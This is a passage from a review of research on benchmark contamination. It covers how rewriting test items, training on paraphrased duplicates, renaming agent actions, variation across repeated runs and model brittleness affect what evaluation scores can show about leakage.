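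They tested 20 rewriting methods. Sixteen are meant to keep the question's meaning, for example by replacing words with synonyms, translating the question or shuffling the answer choices. In the other four, a language model writes a new question based on the old one. The table gives average results for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Method | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
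|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.870 |
| Typing errors | 0.913 | 0.922 | 0.878 |
| Synonyms | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.902 |
| MPA, a combination of six edits | 0.719 | 0.921 | 0.912 |
| New questions, four methods | 0.728–0.766 | 0.951–0.979 | 0.941–0.976 |

Light edits kept fidelity near 0.9 but added little or no resistance. MPA, which adds a scenario, rewords the question and alters the answer choices, greatly lowered fidelity and was still no more resistant than the unchanged items under mild contamination. It did better on some other benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but no method had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged items on all five.

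The data don't justify such a harsh conclusion about the new questions. Sun and colleagues tried those four methods only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and all four beat the unchanged items on both. *JudgeAgent* (2025) similarly reports that training on a benchmark raised scores on its own questions much more than on newly generated ones.

However, the new questions could show high resistance simply because they are easy. If the unexposed model answers nearly all of them correctly, exposure can't change many results. Interpreting resistance therefore also requires the unexposed model's accuracy on the rewritten items.

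The same problem occurs when items are too hard. On RepliQA, which asks about fictional people and places, translation into Chinese had a fidelity of 0.96 and a resistance of 0.97 under mild contamination, compared with 0.71 for the unchanged questions. The fidelity figure is almost meaningless, however, because the unexposed models had probably failed nearly every question in both languages, and two failures count as a match.

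Resistance below 1 also isn't entirely due to exposure. Unlike the unexposed models, the mildly contaminated models had trained on 20,000 other examples, and that training alone could have changed some answers. A better comparison would use a model trained on those 20,000 examples without the benchmark.

Heavy rewriting can also make an item's marked answer wrong. One question in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, is "At what age can you vote?" MPA rewrote it to include a passage about elections and ask for the minimum voting age in the United States. The original question named no country, so the answer marked as correct was wrong for the new question, and a model that answered properly would lose the point.

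An agent task can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a language model adds background to the flight task, including that Ana Ruiz has a basic economy ticket. If the airline's policy forbids changes to such tickets, the agent should now refuse, but the old check would still require a new booking.

### Training on reworded test items

In 2023, Yang and colleagues, who devised the LLM decontaminator, ran the opposite experiment: they trained models on rewritten items and tested them on the originals. They had a language model reword whole test sets until a text-matching program no longer found the overlap, then trained older open models on the reworded sets.

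| Test | Model | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval, coding exercises | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

A much smaller model trained on reworded answers scored higher on HumanEval than GPT-4, which scored 67.0% at the time. Even training on solutions translated from Python into C raised CodeLlama's score to 48.2%.

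This was an extreme case because every test item had a reworded copy in training, and for MMLU the models made 16 passes over the copies. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that the same kind of training inflated the scores of models that answer questions about images. Neither experiment shows what happens to a test item that has no copy in training.

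In 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues tested that by dividing each of three benchmarks in half, training Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items), and testing it on the original items from both halves. The training examples included step-by-step solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. As a control, they also tested Olmo 3 on a related benchmark to see whether it had improved at that kind of problem in general.

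| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen | Rewritten duplicates: seen / unseen | Control before | Control after rewritten duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 86–88% / 86–88% | 28.3% | 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28–39% / 28–37% | 50.1% | 49–51% |
| MBPP, Python exercises | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

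Training on either exact copies or rewritten versions of MuSR mysteries raised accuracy on MuSR by about 20 points, whether or not the test mystery had a duplicate in the training data. Training on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR left accuracy almost unchanged, at 65% to 69%, so a similar subject was not enough. The model seems to have learned how to solve this type of mystery, and a better teacher model produced larger gains.

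The control results are weak evidence that the model learned little beyond that type. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% and random guessing would score about 24%. A modest improvement in reasoning would be hard to detect on a test the model can barely do. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend controls on which the model starts well above chance.

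On ZebraLogic, by contrast, training on paraphrased puzzles raised accuracy on the seen half by only two points and didn't help on the unseen half. When the researchers also shuffled the clues and replaced the subject matter, accuracy fell by more than eight points on both halves. They suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their solutions too unlike the test. The experiment is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

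With MBPP, however, rewritten duplicates also raised the score on its control, HumanEval, by nearly 12 points. The model seems to have improved at short Python exercises in general rather than at MBPP specifically.

### The runs at realistic rates

Duplicates are a small fraction of ordinary training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment at the rate they had estimated for MBPP, about four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. One version of each model trained on 10,000 clean examples. Another trained on the same number, but rewritten MuSR mysteries replaced 500 of the clean examples, four for each of the 125 seen items.

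The table gives the lead of the contaminated version over the clean one after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Lead on seen items | Lead on unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All three leads on unseen items were statistically significant. For Olmo 3, however, there was no difference on unseen items after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are more convincing because the clean versions improved during training, but less than the contaminated ones.

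The duplication rate is realistic for each item but perhaps not for the whole benchmark. Because the researchers duplicated all 125 seen items, MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the training data. They also took the rate from a set of simple coding exercises, and had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows the effect that contamination at this rate could have, but it doesn't show that existing MuSR scores are inflated by ten points.

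### Unique text and independent tasks

Variants of the same parent task can share a solution without sharing any long run of words, so tasks can't be counted as independent just because they are worded differently. Keeping all of a parent's variants on the same side of the train-test split prevents those shared solutions from appearing in both sets.

MuSR is a harder case because scores on the 125 unseen mysteries rose by 20 points even though none of them had a duplicate in training. Even a perfect search for duplicates would have removed none of them. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) treats this as a separate form of contamination, called domain-level contamination, and gives two random splits of one benchmark as an example.

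Comparing seen and unseen items would not have revealed the gain either, because scores on the two halves of MuSR differed by less than half a point after training on rewritten duplicates. As with public and fresh seeds, equal scores are evidence only against memorised answers. A comparison with the model before it was trained on any of the benchmark, or with a clean version like the one in the second experiment, is more informative.

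That 20-point gain is a real improvement at solving the kind of mystery in MuSR, but it would mislead someone who uses MuSR to judge how well a model reasons about unfamiliar problems.

### Agents with renamed actions

A direct equivalent for agents would expose one of two matched agents to the test configurations, then test both on rewritten tasks. No published study seems to have done this. The closest experiment, in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), rewrote the names of the agent's actions but not the tasks.

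Gu and colleagues made two versions of each of 16 environments, replacing the action names with synonyms in one and meaningless symbols in the other. In the synonym version of WebShop, a simulated shop, "click" became "press". The agent still received a description of every action, so an agent that reads the instructions should cope. The researchers compared models before and after training on recorded solutions that used the original names.

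The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B in three environments, with the two renamed versions averaged. SciWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.

| Environment | Original names: before / after training | Renamed actions: before / after training | Gain, original names | Gain, renamed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22.5 / 46.0 | 26.0 / 22.3 | +23.5 | −3.8 |
| SciWorld | 38.7 / 84.7 | 32.7 / 53.8 | +46.0 | +21.1 |
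| WebShop | 16.0 / 86.5 | 13.2 / 77.4 | +70.5 | +64.2 |

Nearly all of the gain carried over in WebShop, about half in SciWorld and none in ALFWorld. The untrained model's scores changed much less, so the new names alone don't explain the losses. *AgentRefine* (2025), an earlier paper, also reworded ALFWorld's actions and found that the success of two agents trained on that environment fell by 25.6% and 30.4%.

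On ALFWorld, the agent's score fell slightly below 26, the level it should have returned to if renaming had only removed what the agent gained from familiar names. Gu and colleagues found trained agents that kept typing the old command after the environment had repeatedly rejected it, so a habit learned in training was getting in their way. A low score on a rewritten test can therefore underestimate what an agent knows about the task.

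Renaming can also make a task harder for models that were not trained on the recorded solutions. Gu and colleagues had not trained GPT-5 mini on them, yet its score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in another version of WebShop with meaningless symbols. It scored 34.2 with synonyms, so the synonym version is the fairer test for WebShop. One of the trained Llama 2 agents fell from 61.2 to 4.4 on that version.

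These experiments changed the interface but not the configurations. They show that what an agent learns in training can depend on irrelevant details, but they can't show how much advantage remains when someone rewrites a leaked flight task.

### Repeated runs

Sun and colleagues' definitions of fidelity and resistance assume that a model gives the same result every time it is given the same item. This was true in their multiple-choice tests, where they took the answer the model rated most probable, but most agents can get different results when they repeat a task.

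Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 70% of the time. Two independent runs disagree if the first succeeds and the second fails, or the reverse, and the probability of that is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

If every task in a benchmark were like this, one run on the originals and one on identical copies would give a fidelity of 0.58. A builder might mistake this variation between runs for an effect of rewriting. The figure also depends on how success is spread across tasks. If the agent always solves half of them and solves the others 40% of the time, its average is still 70%, but two runs disagree on only 24% of tasks.

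The remedy is to run each version at least twice and subtract the disagreement that chance would cause. Let *p* be the agent's success rate on the original task and *q* its rate on the rewritten one. A run on the original and a run on the rewrite disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two on the rewrite with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

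*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*)².

The excess disagreement is the square of the change in success rate. If rewriting lowers the rate from 70% to 40%, the two versions disagree 54% of the time. The agent disagrees with itself 42% of the time on the original and 48% on the rewrite, averaging 45%. The excess is therefore 9 percentage points, or 0.3 squared, which is small for such a large change in difficulty, and a single run per task could easily miss it.

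For resistance, *p* and *q* are the success rates of the unexposed and exposed agents on the same rewritten task. The excess measures the size of the changes but not their direction, so the builder should also report the change in average score.

For scores that are not simply right or wrong, Sun and colleagues instead suggest using the correlation between the two sets of results. With repeated runs, a builder could correlate the success rates task by task. But correlation is unaffected by a uniform change. If rewriting lowered the success rate on every task by exactly 20 points, the correlation would still be 1.

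### Brittleness as a rival explanation

Leakage is only one possible reason an agent might do worse on variants than on the originals. Models can also be brittle, meaning that small changes in a task affect their success even when they have seen no version of it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with newly written questions. It has 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants, such as counting the mugs without steam in different pictures. Sixteen of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers finished collecting the questions, so memory of the originals probably doesn't explain those models' results.

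The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each was 85.8%. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered inconsistently, and half from questions it always got wrong. Failing one version was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others.

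In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 runs on the other three variants. If one of those three had been an old public question and the difficult variant its rewrite, success would have fallen from about 97% to 28%, and many people would have taken that drop as proof of memorisation.

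Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one model fail, so their results exaggerate how brittle models are on ordinary questions. Each question also requires only a single answer, without tools or a series of actions. But the experiment shows that large differences between siblings can occur without leakage.

Brittleness doesn't necessarily lower average accuracy, because some variants will be easier for a model than the original. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models and removed chance variation between runs. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points. Yet one small model's usual result on the paraphrases differed from its result on the original for 23% of TruthfulQA questions, while its overall accuracy didn't change.

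Most of these changes should cancel out in a large benchmark but may not in a small one. If 20% of results change in random directions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about two percentage points with 500 tasks and ten points with 20. A ten-point drop on 20 rewritten tasks is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Random variation between runs doesn't cancel out if researchers retest only the tasks that the agent solved the first time. An agent with a 70% success rate on every task will solve about 70% of those tasks again, which looks like a 30-point drop from a perfect score.

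*Reveree* (2026) studied agents that analyse compiled programs to find a hidden code. The researchers renamed and paraphrased the challenges that each model had already solved. On picoCTF, where models could recall codes from the descriptions alone, the success rate changed by at most five points. It fell on NYU-CTF, where the researchers found minimal recall. The size of the drop was therefore a poor guide to leakage. Some of the NYU-CTF drop may be due to the way the researchers selected the tasks, and the small change on picoCTF may mean that the models still recognised the paraphrased challenges.

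Tests of coding agents provide more evidence that a drop in score needn't come from memory. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested models on SWE-bench tasks altered without changing their meaning. Scores fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and six of the drops were statistically significant. With one scaffold, Claude Opus lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro. If memory were the main cause, one would expect the larger loss on Verified, where OpenAI had found more signs of exposure.

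The size of the loss also depended on the scaffold. On Verified, a Qwen model lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.2 with another, although its training data was the same. A scaffold might affect how much a model recalls, but it is at least as likely to affect how well the model handles an unfamiliar version of the code.

Misunderstandings also matter less in some environments than in others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that rewording instructions made little difference for most leading models on τ-bench, but caused large drops for several on GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches. Only a few sequences of tool calls are valid in τ-bench, so a slightly different reading often leads to the same actions, whereas in GAIA it can lead to a completely different search.

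An unexposed agent helps separate leakage from brittleness, because it faces the same variants without any memory of the originals. The useful number is the difference between the two drops:

(exposed on originals − exposed on variants) − (unexposed on originals − unexposed on variants).

Suppose the exposed agent falls from 80% to 65% and the unexposed one from 60% to 52%. The drops are 15 and 8 points, so exposure accounts for at most about seven points of the exposed agent's drop, apart from sampling error. Without the unexposed agent for comparison, the builder would have attributed all 15 points to leakage.

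Even those seven points could come from habits like those Gu and colleagues observed, rather than from remembered answers. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about altered ALFWorld games, which an agent may fail only because its training included nothing like the alteration. The paper proposes training another agent on altered games. If that agent succeeds, the first one probably lacked practice with such changes rather than ability.
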